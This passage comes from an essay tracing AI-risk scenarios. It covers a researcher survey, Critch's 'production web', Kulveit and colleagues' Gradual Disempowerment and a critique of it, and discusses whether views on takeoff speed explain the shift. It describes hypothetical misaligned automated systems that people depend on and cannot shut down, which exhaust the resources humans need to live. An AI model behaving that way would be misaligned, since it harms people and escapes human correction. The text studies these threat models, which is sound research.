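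The options were a single hostile AI that quickly takes over, Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimates for all five were between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Individual answers varied widely, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70 percent or more. The median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

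Since their first year in the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario. This is the best available figure on how opinion changed, but it doesn't measure belief in a fast takeoff. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that some respondents may have decided only that another catastrophe was likely to happen first.

They also noted that the single-AI scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest, even though the median researcher no longer considered it more likely. None of the options was competition among digital minds, so a respondent who feared the mindless outsourcers would probably have had to choose "other".

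### Critch's production web

The mathematician Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made competition central again in March 2021. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another because they can close deals faster. They replace their remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

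By the time people realise that this "production web" does not serve their interests, they depend on it and cannot shut it down. It uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive. Bostrom's uploads also give up their functions one at a time, but they disappear because nobody needs whole minds, whereas Critch's humans die because nobody protects their environment.

Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with loose rules grow until stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way, which was his point. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Making one company's AI safe would not stop the production web, because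 another company would take its place.

One objection is that a company could automate completely, trade in the same network and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. If every company did this, competition would not have to kill anyone. The companies in Critch's scenario don't follow their shareholders' wishes, partly because their real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody chose deliberately. So the catastrophe he describes depends on misaligned AI as well as on competition. But even companies that did follow their shareholders' wishes could destroy the atmosphere if each one gained from polluting and suffered only a small part of the harm.

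Critch's post also suggests that people who expected a fast takeoff had reason to study competition. In one version of the production web, software organisations own and trade things by themselves, and within about two years they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Someone who expected an extremely fast takeoff in 2008 could have written this story. Three years after *Takeoff speeds*, Critch complained that the people doing technical work on existential risk were still almost entirely separate from those doing technical work on group processes.

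### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest later version of the slow scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They ask why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. They think this is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems cannot function without people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60 percent of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

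If AI can do all this work, each of those reasons weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies and governments that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind those that don't. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. A graph in the paper shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete, much as they can in the second version of Hanson's growth model.

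People would presumably try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving the problem in one place can move it to another. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The researchers also think that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

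Other researchers soon treated this as a standard category of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control as a separate pathway and bases its diagram on a gradual disempowerment scenario. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had meanwhile developed a related account, in which many smaller harms weaken society until another shock causes irreversible collapse.

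In August 2026, Jedlička (2026) objected on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide. People respond to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them could organise before it does. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expected approach of very advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives.

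The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why they expect each to fall short. They also include one effect of expectations, which is that people who foresee automation may stop investing in human skills. But their explanation relies heavily on the claim that whoever resists will lose to competitors, and Jedlička is right that political movements have sometimes changed what competitors are allowed to do. If his wider argument is right, the future is harder to predict but not clearly safer, because a conflict over AI could produce a treaty or give governments another reason to automate their armies.

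### What the new stories inherited

| Scenario | Who competes | What competition favours | How people lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2004) | Uploads and rented modules | Cheap, tireless work | They give up leisure, then whole minds |
| Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) | Emulations | Short-lived copies of a few very productive people | Ordinary humans are too slow to compete |
| *What failure looks like*, measurement story | Institutions that use AI | Whatever raises a measured score | They can no longer correct the measures |
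| Critch | Automated companies | Fast production | The companies use up what humans need to live |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, states and cultures | Doing without people | Institutions stop needing them |

Few of these ideas came directly from Bostrom's 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and his 2002 paper, as well as Hanson's *The Age of Em*, but not the 2004 paper. Critch's list of earlier work includes Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* and *Ascended Economy?* and a 2016 paper on AI races that Bostrom co-wrote, but nothing by Hanson and none of Bostrom's writing on competing digital minds. Alexander seems to have been the main link, since he had responded to Bostrom's Disneyland passage in 2014 and is cited by both Critch and Kulveit's group. Christiano names neither Bostrom nor Hanson, although he said that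 none of his concerns were new. He credited one example to Wei Dai, who had commented on Bostrom's 2004 paper years earlier.

Later authors dropped brain emulation because, as Alexander pointed out, machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. This removed a consolation, since Hanson's emulations were at least people, while a trained network may have nothing human about it. The later stories also contain little about space settlement and are set in a much nearer future. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through gradual loss of control at 50 percent, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040.

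Hanson's view also changed. Kulveit and colleagues cite two essays, from 2023 and 2024, in which he warns that cultures may drift into catastrophe because too little selection now acts on them. This is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's fear, but it means the leading expert on the competitive future was no longer calm about where our values were heading.

### Does the timing fit?

Christiano's work from 2018 to 2019 fits the takeoff explanation well. He argued against a sudden takeoff, then described a catastrophe that made sense only without one, and explained the connection. But he is one person, and much of the other evidence fits less well. *The Age of Em* and *Ascended Economy?* both came out in 2016, before his essay. The first scenarios to replace the single hostile AI were still mostly about misaligned systems, and competition did not become central again until 2021. Economies, states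 and cultures were not treated in detail until 2025.

Doubting a sudden takeoff could also simply make people less worried. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, people generally regarded a slow takeoff as safer.

In the same years, companies were also training AI on measurable targets and selling it to the public, so readers no longer had to imagine uploaded minds to see how software might replace workers such as accountants. The field had grown too. A reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that people with different worries about AI already existed in 2010, and that the community had since let more of them in. These changes probably explain why *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025 better than an essay from 2018 does.

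A cleaner test would need belief in a sudden takeoff to rise again while everything else stayed the same. Christiano's apparent move from 30 percent to nearly even odds was a small rise in that belief, and it does not seem to have reduced interest in the slow scenarios.
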